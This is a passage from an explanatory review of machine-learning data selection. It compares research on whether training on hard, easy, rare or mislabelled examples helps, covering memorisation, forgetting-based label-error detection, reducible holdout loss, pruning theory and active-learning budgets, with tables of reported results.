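
| Training pairs | SNLI | ANLI | WANLI | MNLI |
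|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 86.0 | 36.9 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| Medium and hard | 76.3 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 69.8 |
| Hard and impossible | 33.6 | 34.0 | 45.9 | 32.7 |
| All four groups | 79.1 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 73.5 |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33%, so training on only hard and impossible pairs taught the model almost nothing. The 45.9% on WANLI may be no better than guessing, since nearly half of a random sample from that source had the same label. Some of the drop could also come from training runs in which the model never began to learn. The most informative comparison is with the model trained on all four groups. Half of its training pairs were still hard or impossible, yet it scored 45 points higher on SNLI. Leaving out the easier pairs therefore did much more harm than including the difficult ones.

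However, Snijders and colleagues found that the impossible pairs from SNLI and WANLI often had wrong labels or no clear answer. One pair describes a skier "on the edge of a ramp made of metal bars" but is labelled as not implying that the skier was on the edge of the ramp. The impossible pairs from ANLI had fewer such faults and more often required arithmetic with dates or close reading of a long passage. ANLI was also the only test set on which training on medium and hard pairs worked better than training on easy and medium ones.

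A learner without labels can't remove impossible examples in advance, but it can avoid isolated ones. In *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024), choosing the most uncertain image from each cluster worked worse than also favouring images in crowded parts of the cluster. Favouring crowded parts should help the learner avoid single odd images. It may do little about collective outliers, such as thousands of questions about text in photographs, because these form a crowded region of their own.

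Some of these groups are probably smaller with newer models, because current vision-language models can read text in photographs and interpret many symbols. But a better model can't make an ambiguous question clear, and people are unsure about these questions too.

In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used questions from VQA-2 and from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Ten people had answered each question and stated whether they were sure. Lan and colleagues divided the questions into equal-sized groups by how sure people were, then trained four recent models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.6, on each group. Results were best with the questions people were sure about and worst with those they were unsure about. Adding the latter to the other questions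 also made the results worse.

These differences depend heavily on the measure. The usual accuracy score gives full credit for any answer that at least three of the ten people gave, and on this score the groups differed only slightly. Lan and colleagues multiply it by how sure those people were, so an answer from four people with an average confidence of 0.5 earns half credit. On the new score, a model trained on unsure answers could lose credit for giving answers that people were less sure of, even if those answers were just as common. All the recent models except one specialised model also started with some ability to answer questions about images, so they relied less on the training set for typical cases. Lan and colleagues selected questions by people's uncertainty, not the model's, so their results don't show whether uncertainty sampling would still fail on these models as it did on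 the older ones.

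## Can useful hard examples be told apart from bad ones?

The simplest protection against bad hard examples is to discard the examples ranked hardest, as Zheng and colleagues' cut-off and Horváth and colleagues' folded score do. This removes mislabelled examples and unlearnable questions. It also removes correctly labelled examples of rare types, which a network may not be able to learn to classify from the rest of the dataset.

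### The only example of its kind

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep rare examples. In its model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed close up, among leaves or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution is called long-tailed. Some subpopulations will appear in the dataset only once. A network may be able to classify them only by memorising that one example, which means learning a label that can't be predicted from the rest of the data.

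Memorising the example is worthwhile if its subpopulation is common enough. In a dataset of 50,000 images, a single image could come from a subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 of all images. Memorising it then corrects the prediction for one test image in 50,000, and these gains add up across thousands of such subpopulations. The image could also come from a subpopulation that makes up one in 50 million, and memorising it is then almost useless. The training set contains one image in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart and has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the first.

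Feldman proves that every such single example that a learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here n is the number of examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over subpopulations. The probability that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once.

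Suppose there are n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the k-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Fitting none of them raises the error rate by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, which falls to about 7 after allowing for lucky guesses among ten classes. That is a large increase compared with the best possible learner's error rate, which is about 15% in this case.

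The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If nothing else in the data bears on an example's label, the given label is the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. But if a mislabelled example comes from a common subpopulation, a classifier can infer its true class from the other examples, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

Feldman assumes that a learner does poorly on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example. This is most plausible for a network trained from scratch. A pretrained network may already recognize a rare bird, in which case discarding a picture of it would reduce the network's accuracy less.

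### What memorised examples contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They measured memorisation as the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. If these are 95% and 10%, the memorisation score is 0.85. Because leaving out each image in turn would take millions of training runs, they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not.

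On ImageNet, about 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included outliers and labelling errors, so the valid rare ones probably help accuracy more than the average memorised image does.

The same networks also show which training images help with which test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs contained 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell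 from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that drop came from the 888 images.

This strongly supports the long-tail argument, although near-duplicates exaggerate the effect. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 contains many such pairs. More than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike but didn't come from the same set of photographs. The images a classifier processes in everyday use would probably include fewer near-copies of its training images.

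Rare examples and errors both get high memorisation scores, so the score can't separate them. Their effects on the model's predictions for other images can distinguish them, but measuring those effects requires thousands of training runs. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of the network, which was 720 times faster, but this found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method.

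### What a network forgets first

Another approach, which needs less computation, checks whether new data contradicts what a network has memorised. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a dataset in half, train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, then continue training on the second half alone. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never again gets it right.

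Suppose the first half contains a cat labelled "dog". The second half contains many correctly labelled cats, and training on them soon changes the network's answer for that picture from "dog" to "cat". If the first half also contains the dataset's only picture of a rare bird, the network's answer for it changes more slowly, because nothing in the second half resembles it closely. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many more input dimensions than examples. At a suitable point in the second stage, the classifier has forgotten the wrong label but not the rare example. With unlimited training it forgets both. The proof assumes that the second half contains no wrong labels and no rare examples.

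To test the method, they randomly changed 10% of the labels in each half and measured how well different signals found the wrong ones. The table gives each signal's AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the network learns the label for good | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 | 0.973 |
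| Share of epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Average probability of the given label | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 | 0.965 |
| Forgetting count | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 | 0.377 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues write that the older signals range from 0.58 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10, but their table lists 0.947 for one of them, the average probability, slightly more than the 0.938 for forgetting time, the new method. On CIFAR-100, the share of correct epochs also does better than forgetting time. Forgetting time alone is therefore a good detector of wrong labels but not clearly the best, though combining it with learning time gave the highest or joint highest figure on all four datasets.

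The low figures for forgetting counts may help explain why the counts gave mixed results in pruning. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network often learns wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them. Mislabelled examples then have low counts and can even rank below correctly labelled ones, as they did on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

The main advantage of forgetting time is that it spares useful examples. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, Maini and colleagues found that removing the images a network learned last reduced accuracy more than removing random images. Removing the images it forgot first reduced accuracy less than random removal, and improved accuracy when they had added wrong labels. They also built a 20-class dataset from CIFAR-100 in which each class had subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Networks learned the smaller subgroups later, but forgetting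 time was only weakly related to subgroup size, so a filter based on forgetting time should not single out rare groups for removal.

They also tried the method on movie-review sentences without adding noise. The ten quickly forgotten sentences they list all have wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" marked as positive. The examples are encouraging, but a list of ten doesn't show how many errors the method missed.

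The method fails if the learning rate in the second stage is too low, because the network then forgets nothing, or too high, because it can then forget everything. Quick forgetting also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A network that Maini and colleagues trained to tell horses from airplanes soon forgot horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones, because it had relied on the background. Those images had correct labels and were probably the ones most needed to teach the network not to rely on the background. The method probably also misses mistakes that annotators make consistently. If they confuse the same two breeds of dog in both halves of the data, training on the second half will reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

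Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, looked for a signal that needs no second stage. They made images harder by leaving fewer images in a class, making its images more varied, or moving images towards the decision boundary, and they varied the amount of label noise separately. Signals such as loss rose with both difficulty and noise. The exception was the distance between an example and the average of its labelled class, measured in the network's last layer of features when training accuracy first reaches 50%. It rose with noise but not with difficulty. This distance works when a mislabelled image looks unlike the class on its label, so it could miss plausible-looking errors.

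### Predictions that keep changing

Chang and colleagues give more weight to examples whose predicted probabilities vary during training, rather than removing suspicious examples. Typical examples and examples the model keeps getting wrong both receive less weight, because their probabilities vary little. Rank variance uses a similar idea but compares several networks instead of several moments in one training run.

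The method first trains normally for some epochs. It then weights each example by the standard deviation of its recorded probabilities, corrected for short records, plus the dataset average of that corrected value. Because of the added average, an example whose predictions never vary still gets half the average weight, so typical examples stay in the training set. The table gives test error in percent.

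| Examples given more weight | MNIST | MNIST, 10% of labels reassigned at random | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.81 | 34.04 |
| Hard | 0.48 | 0.92 | 34.55 |
| Easy | 0.56 | 0.72 | 33.65 |
| Varying predictions | 0.48 | 0.61 | 33.69 |

Favouring hard examples helped on clean MNIST and hurt on the noisy version, while favouring easy ones did the reverse. Favouring examples whose predictions varied did well on both, which is useful when nobody knows how noisy the labels are. On CIFAR-100, the gain from this third method was small and no better than the gain from favouring easy examples. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the epoch with the lowest test error.

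The signal fails when a network fits the whole training set within a few epochs. Chang and colleagues found that the most uncertain examples are then often outliers, and they had to use smaller networks for their text datasets to avoid this. A likely reason is that memorising a wrong label also makes its probability vary. If the probability is 0.02 for half of the recorded epochs and 0.98 for the other half, the standard deviation is 0.48, almost the maximum of 0.5. This is a serious limit because large modern networks memorise easily.

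### Checking against held-out data

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, try to choose the examples that would most improve predictions on a holdout set, a separate sample from the same source. Testing this directly would require a trial update for every candidate. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, because the amount by which an example helps to predict the holdout labels equals the amount by which the holdout set helps to predict the example's label. With some approximations, this gives the reducible holdout loss:

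reducible holdout loss = L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; H)

The first term is the current model's loss on example x with label y after training on D, the data used so far. The second is the loss of another model trained only on the holdout set H. The table gives four invented examples.

| Example | Probability of given label, current model | Probability, holdout model | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
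|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable but not yet learned | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Typical and already learned | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 0.00 |
| Valid, only one of its kind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Ranking by reducible loss puts the learnable example ahead of the mislabelled one, because the holdout set shows that the learnable example's label follows a pattern. Ranking by current loss would reverse that order. At every training step, Mindermann and colleagues score a large random batch by reducible loss and train on the top tenth. The next table compares the final test accuracy (in percent) of this method with that of ordinary random sampling and of choosing the examples with the highest loss.

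| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M | 70 | 65 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% uniform noise | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% uniform noise | 50 | 4 | 60 |

Clothing1M is the most relevant test because its label errors are real. On this dataset, the method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random sampling across several networks. The saving in computation was smaller because every step also involves scoring a large batch. In the one comparison that included this scoring and the training of the holdout model, the method used 2.7 times less computation. The CIFAR comparisons somewhat favor the method because all methods trained on half of the images, but only reducible loss also used the other half, as its holdout set.

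The holdout set does not have to be hand-checked. For Clothing1M, it was a tenth of the noisy training set, and the holdout model reached only 62% accuracy. Random errors do little harm because a model can't predict them from other examples. Consistent errors are a bigger concern because a holdout model that has learned them would make the wrong labels look learnable. Trusted labels would help with consistent errors.

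Reducible loss works less well for rare examples. If a subpopulation makes up one in 50,000 images, a holdout set of 5,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. The holdout model then usually predicts the subpopulation no better than the current model does, so an example from it scores about as low as a mislabeled one. Mindermann and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they kept all the images in 20 CIFAR-100 classes but only 6% of the images in the other 80. Loss-based selection picked more images from the rare classes than random sampling did, while reducible loss picked somewhat fewer.

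Mindermann and colleagues consider it desirable to favor common classes, because these contribute more to average accuracy. Feldman argues that rare types can matter a great deal together even if each one matters little. The right choice depends partly on whether users care about accuracy on average or for every group. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge the risk to minority groups and suggest training the holdout model on a more balanced sample.

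### Wrong labels that are easy to learn

The methods so far mostly look for errors among examples that are hard to learn or hard to predict. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, show that the errors a network learns early can be the most harmful. They gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, with the probability of an error depending on the image. They trained a network on these labels and recorded when it first predicted each image's given label in two consecutive epochs.

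Next, they sorted the mislabelled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest learned. They added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images and trained a new network each time. In each training set, about 12% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy was significantly lower with the earliest-learned errors than with those learned later. The same happened on CIFAR-100. A separate estimate of how much each image raised the loss on clean validation data averaged 4.96 for the earliest group and 3.01 for the latest. For correctly labelled images learned early, the average was −2.22, meaning they were estimated to lower the loss.

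Early-learned errors often look like the class they are labelled as. For example, one picture labelled "ship" shows an airplane above a large expanse of sea. It is an unusual picture of an airplane, but the wrong label is easy to learn because it fits the sea. In a test with 20% label noise, 54% of the early-learned errors were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class, compared with 5% of the other errors. Forouzesh and Thiran's distance measure would therefore probably miss many early-learned errors.

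This seems to conflict with Oyen and colleagues' finding that wrong labels far from the true boundary do the most damage, since an airplane above the sea is probably near the boundary with ships. Both results may hold if the harm from a wrong label depends on how many correct labels are nearby. Oyen and colleagues concentrated their errors in particular regions, where wrong labels could outnumber correct ones. In Yuan and colleagues' data, a mislabelled picture of a typical airplane still has thousands of correctly labelled airplane pictures near it, while one of an airplane above the sea has few.

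Easy examples can therefore be mislabeled too. When Yuan and colleagues selected the 60% of images that the network learned earliest, 4.6% of the selected labels were wrong under uniform noise and 12.5% when errors depended on the image. Both figures are far below the original 40%, so learning speed is still a useful filter. In one test by Horváth and colleagues, the easiest examples had almost no errors, but the researchers had deliberately placed the wrong labels on images with large gradients.

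Yuan and colleagues add a second check, called Early Cutting, which re-examines the early-learned images using the network from a later epoch. It removes an image if the later network has a high loss on its label, confidently predicts another class, and would have nearly the same loss if the image changed slightly. With image-dependent noise, this removed another 300 images, 91% of them mislabelled, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. With uniform noise, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

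The full method also did well on human labeling errors. On the noisier CIFAR-10N labels, it reached 87.4%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training and 86.3% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100N, the figures were 66.5%, 54.5% and 58.6%. The extra check probably accounts for only part of the gap on CIFAR-100N, because the full method also trains two networks that learn from each other's predictions. It also sets the number of images to keep according to the noise rate, which developers rarely know. Yuan and colleagues warn that the check could discard valid examples from rare classes, because a later network may confidently misclassify those too.

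### Keeping the example and replacing its label

An example with a doubtful label can still be useful if the label is ignored. In another version of their method, Yuan and colleagues kept the filtered-out images without their labels and used MixMatch, in which a network guesses labels for unlabelled images and learns from its guesses. With 40% image-dependent noise, this raised accuracy from 90.7% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.9% to 75.4% on CIFAR-100. These gains are much larger than those from the extra check, which suggests that many of the discarded images were useful and only their labels were bad.

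Relabelling with a network is least likely to work for the rare examples in Feldman's argument. Their labels are valuable because the rest of the data does not predict them, so a network trained on that data will often guess wrong and replace a correct label with an error. Those labels have to be checked by a person or by a model that has learned about such examples from other data.

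## When is it best to keep only the hard examples?

If the labels are right and examples are plentiful, many of the objections to training on hard examples no longer apply. Two theories give the conditions under which hard or easy examples make the best training set for simple classifiers. In experiments with labelling budgets, the best choice similarly shifts from typical examples to uncertain ones as the budget grows.

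### A student that learns from a teacher

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues analyse a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of N random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its label is the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, using a fixed list of N weights called the "teacher", and every label is correct. The classifier, called the "student", is another list of N weights, trained to match the teacher. Its error rate is the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, divided by 180°, so a student 18° away from the teacher misclassifies 10% of inputs.

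An example is hard if it lies close to the decision boundary. Sorscher and colleagues measure this distance for every example using a rough first student model, called the probe. They keep the closest fraction of examples and train a new student to separate the classes among them with the widest possible gap.

When the probe's boundary matches the teacher's, keeping the hardest examples is much better than random selection if the original dataset has many examples per weight. If it has few, keeping the hardest is worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest works better.

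A cruder student shows why easy examples help at first. It reverses the sign of every input labelled negative, then averages all the inputs. Each example adds its distance from the boundary in the teacher's direction, plus random noise in every other direction. The table shows the result with 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples kept from a pool of 10,000.

| Tenth of the pool kept | Average distance from the boundary | Angle to the teacher | Error |
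|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 2.06 | 26° | 14% |
| Random | 0.80 | 51° | 29% |
| Hardest | 0.06 | 86° | 48% |

The hardest inputs barely point towards either class, so their average is almost all noise.

The advantage reverses once a student is close to the teacher. A student 5° away misclassifies 2.8% of inputs, and more than nine-tenths of these mistakes fall in the hardest tenth of inputs, with practically none in the easiest tenth. A new label from the hardest tenth therefore contradicts the student's prediction one time in four, compared with one time in 36 for a random input. Sorscher and colleagues describe easy examples as giving coarse information about the boundary and hard ones as giving fine detail.

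With random examples, error falls in inverse proportion to their number. With a fixed share of the hardest examples, error falls exponentially at first, then settles into the same slow decline. Sustaining the fast decline requires discarding a larger share as the original dataset grows, so the theory doesn't support a fixed rule such as "keep the hardest 20%".

### What an inaccurate ranking costs

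These results assume that the probe ranks the examples correctly. If the probe's boundary is tilted, the examples closest to it may lie far from the true boundary, and their labels are less informative. Sorscher and colleagues calculate how much pruning is useful when the original dataset is very large.

| Angle between probe and teacher | Probe's error rate | Smallest keep fraction that still helps |
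|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | No lower limit |
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 46% |

Even a probe that classifies 94% of inputs correctly is therefore too inaccurate to justify discarding 90% of the data. This requirement is strict, because developers usually prune to avoid training an accurate model on the full dataset.

Sorscher and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, error fell only at the slow rate when they ranked images with a network trained for 4 epochs, but it fell faster when they used one trained for 40. Longer training is riskier when many labels are wrong, because the network can memorise the wrong labels.

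The switch from easy to hard examples also appeared when a network was trained on CIFAR-10 examples ranked by EL2N. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues reduced error faster than usual by pruning a larger share of the data when they started with more of it. These results show that the theory applies to more than linear classifiers.

On ImageNet, however, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, even with the best difficulty scores. Most of the scores they compared worked poorly there. One of the best was Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which takes a lot of compute. Scoring each image by its distance to the nearest cluster centre takes much less compute and did about as well at this level of pruning. All the scores made the classes less balanced, and the researchers had to partly rebalance them to avoid losing accuracy.

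Sorscher and colleagues took an image model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and trained it further on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10. It did as well as or better than when they used all of CIFAR-10. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, accuracy collapsed when networks were trained from scratch on a similar tenth. The pretrained model had probably already learned what typical animals and vehicles look like, so it needed fewer typical examples in the new training set.

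### A labeller that makes mistakes

Sorscher and colleagues' teacher never gives a wrong label. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, extend the theory to one that does. They use three directions, each of which defines a linear boundary:

- The truth determines the correct label of every input, including the test inputs.
- The labeller determines the labels in the training set.
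- The selector determines how difficult each training example appears.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. If ρ is the cosine between the labeller's direction and the true one, the labeller's error rate is arccos(ρ)/π. This rate is zero at ρ = 1, 14.4% at ρ = 0.9, and 50% at ρ = 0, where the labels are no better than guesses. The same formula gives the selector's error rate from the cosine between its direction and the true one.

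In this model, label noise rises steeply with difficulty because wrong labels lie between the labeller's boundary and the true one. At ρ = 0.9 and with a perfect selector, about 45% of the labels in the hardest tenth of the data are wrong, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 in the easiest tenth.

Dohmatob and colleagues then state which selection rule is best. They compare symmetric rules, which keep or discard an example according to its distance from the selector's boundary and treat both sides alike. All the rules keep the same fraction of the data, and the labeller and selector agree more often than chance. The learner is a linear classifier trained with squared loss, and the result applies in the limit of unlimited data per dimension and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The theorem has two parts:

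- If the labeller and selector are both excellent (both cosines approach 1), keeping the hardest examples gives lower error than any other symmetric rule. That includes rules that keep a band of easy examples as well.
- If the labeller is poor (ρ is below 1) but the selector is excellent, keeping the easiest examples gives the lowest error.

The first part is too strong as a statement about the limit, because with correct labels, a perfect selector and unlimited data, any symmetric rule finds the true boundary and reaches zero error. Keeping hard examples helps by making the error fall faster before that limit. The table shows this for a keep fraction of 10% and a perfect selector. The middle column assumes 100 kept examples per dimension, and the last column assumes unlimited data.

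| Examples kept | Error with perfect labels | Error when 14.4% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 0.13% | 14.3% |
| Second-hardest tenth | 0.12% | 13.8% |
| Random tenth | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| Easiest tenth | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| Hardest 5% and easiest 5% | 5.2% | 24% |

With perfect labels, training on the hardest tenth of examples works far better than training on random or easy ones, though the next-hardest tenth works marginally better. This setting provides the strongest theoretical case against mixing, because replacing half of the hard examples with easy ones raises the error about fortyfold. Much of that increase comes from squared loss, which penalises a classifier for placing an easy example too far on the correct side of the boundary. Cross-entropy has no such penalty, so mixing would probably raise the error less.

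The last column confirms the second part of the theorem. Keeping the easiest tenth gives 0.04% error even though the labeller is wrong 14.4% of the time. The perfect selector uses the true boundary to choose examples, so its choices reveal where that boundary is. The kept examples form two groups at opposite ends of the true direction, and the labels are needed only to match each group to its class. In the theory, the learner doesn't see the selector's labels, but a developer with such an accurate selector could use it to relabel the data.

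The theorem compares subsets of equal size, so it doesn't show that pruning beats using all the data. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 or 5,000 examples and a good or poor labeller. Keeping only hard examples beat using all the data only with a good labeller and 5,000 examples. In the other three combinations, discarding nothing worked best.

The theorem also doesn't carry over to predicting numbers instead of classes. For that task, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the best rule keeps the examples nearest to the selector's boundary, those farthest from it, or some of each.

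### The crossover on ImageNet

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the switch from easy to hard examples on ImageNet. They trained a network on some of the images, used it to label images and rank them by difficulty, and trained a new network on the easiest or hardest of them. Keeping the easy examples gave lower error when the first network had learned from 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones gave lower error when it had learned from all 1.2 million. In the second case, the error was close to that of a network trained with the original labels. The number of training steps was the same for every dataset size.

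The crossover is good evidence that the best choice can reverse on a realistic task. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the second part requires a selector much better than the labeller, and here one network served as both. When the two are identical and data is unlimited, the linear theory predicts that every symmetric rule recovers the labeller's boundary, so no rule beats another.

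A larger initial dataset also gives the labeller more to learn from and probably leaves more examples to select from. Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts a switch from the amount of data alone. The experiment would have to vary label quality and dataset size separately to show which matters more.

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when models are trained repeatedly on their own output. In a second ImageNet experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues prevented it by keeping hard examples in every round, while training on all the examples made the network steadily worse. This seems to contradict the theory, since they suggest that keeping easy examples should help to prevent collapse because a model trained this way is a poor labeller.

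The likely explanation is that they kept only hard examples that were also "valid". Their theory covers a selector that discards any example whose label it disagrees with. If the selector is accurate, this removes most of the wrong labels and leaves hard examples whose labels are much closer to those of an excellent labeller. The check needs an independent source of information, because a network that checks its own labels will agree with all of them. The experiment therefore supports keeping hard examples whose labels have been independently verified, but not hard examples in general.

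Dohmatob and colleagues also apply their theory to language models from 2024 and 2025 that were trained to solve competition mathematics problems. On the AIME contest as a whole, training on 1,000 selected examples gave 56.7% accuracy, while training on the full set of 59,000 gave 53.3%. On the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave 28.4% and a million gave 64.9%. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model was already strong on most questions but needed more data for the hardest, where it was weak. This explanation is plausible, but the figures come from separate studies with different training data, and 10,000 examples gave better results on the hardest questions than 114,000 (52.1% against 47.9%).

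### Small and large labelling budgets

In active learning, the amount of labelled data starts small and grows, so the best examples to label may change along the way. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model of two regions, one of which takes fewer examples to learn. Let p be the easy region's share of the data, and let E(m) be the error in that region after m labels there. In the hard region, each label is worth only a fraction s of a label, so the error after m labels is E(sm). With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

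p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(s·m₂).

A learner should label whichever region lowers this total faster. Hacohen and colleagues use an example with p = 0.8, s = 0.1 and an error that falls exponentially. If E(m) = e^(−m/100), one more label has the following effect after different numbers of random labels.

| Random labels so far | Error removed by one more easy label | Error removed by one more hard label |
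|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 points | 0.02 points |
| 473 | 0.018 points | 0.018 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 points | 0.016 points |

At 100 labels, an easy label is worth about 18 hard ones, but at 1,000, a hard label is worth about 60 easy ones. The exact point where the preference switches depends on invented numbers, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that it switches from easy to hard exactly once whenever error falls exponentially. Real networks often learn more slowly than that, and the theorem also assumes that labels in one region don't help with the other.

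TypiClust is a method for small labelling budgets. It first trains a network on the unlabelled images to measure how similar they are. It then divides the images into as many clusters as there will be labelled images, and picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no labelled image yet. The most typical image is the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

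TypiClust groups images into clusters and picks the most typical image from each to be labelled. With ten labelled images from CIFAR-10, and a training method that also learns from the unlabelled ones, it reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than random selection. Uncertainty-based methods did no better than random selection with so few labels. Accuracy was low when Hacohen and colleagues picked the least typical image from each cluster, and also when they picked the most typical images without clustering, because many of those looked nearly the same.

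A network trained on ten images estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so uncertain examples might be useful if they could be identified accurately. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training another network on all of CIFAR-10 and using its margins to find the uncertain images. Training on these images gave even worse results than ordinary uncertainty sampling, so the problem at a small budget is the uncertain examples themselves. Ordinary uncertainty sampling may do less harm because its unreliable estimates make its choices closer to random.

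Developers can have difficulty deciding whether a budget counts as small. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which tries both types of strategy on the labelled data and picks one. However, SelectAL has to train many models, and Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland report in *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) that it gave inconsistent answers when they tried to reproduce it. The 2023 paper also shows that choosing the least typical examples beats random selection once the budget is large, though it isn't the best method there.

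Bae and colleagues instead use one rule for every budget. They give each image in the pool a score equal to its uncertainty multiplied by its similarity to the nearest labelled image. The similarity is e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the two images and σ sets how far a label's influence extends. They pick the image whose label would raise the average score most, add it to the labelled set, and repeat.

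Two adjustments move the rule from typical examples to uncertain ones as labels accumulate:

1. The method adjusts the model's probabilities so that they match its accuracy on held-out labelled data. An early model is usually wrong, so it becomes about equally uncertain of every image, and the rule then depends almost entirely on coverage.
2. It sets σ to the smallest distance between any two labelled images. This distance shrinks as the labelled set grows, until each label covers little more than its own image, and the rule becomes ordinary uncertainty sampling.

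The table shows the average lead over random selection in percentage points. MaxHerding is the same rule without the uncertainty. It improves on ProbCover, the coverage method that Shafir and colleagues built on.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small budget | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, large | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −1.8 | −1.6 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
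| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

The reversal is clear on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, TypiClust beat margin sampling by about 4 points with a small budget and trailed it by about 3 with a large one. On ImageNet, where Bae and colleagues used features from a pretrained network, uncertainty sampling beat random selection even with the small budget, although methods that favour coverage gained much more.

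Uncertainty herding had the largest lead in every column, and also on the other three datasets Bae and colleagues tested. It narrowly beat pure uncertainty sampling even at large budgets, so uncertain examples alone were not quite the best choice there. Bae and colleagues set the boundaries between small, medium and large budgets by hand. A developer with a new dataset wouldn't know where those boundaries fall, which is a good reason to use a rule that adapts.

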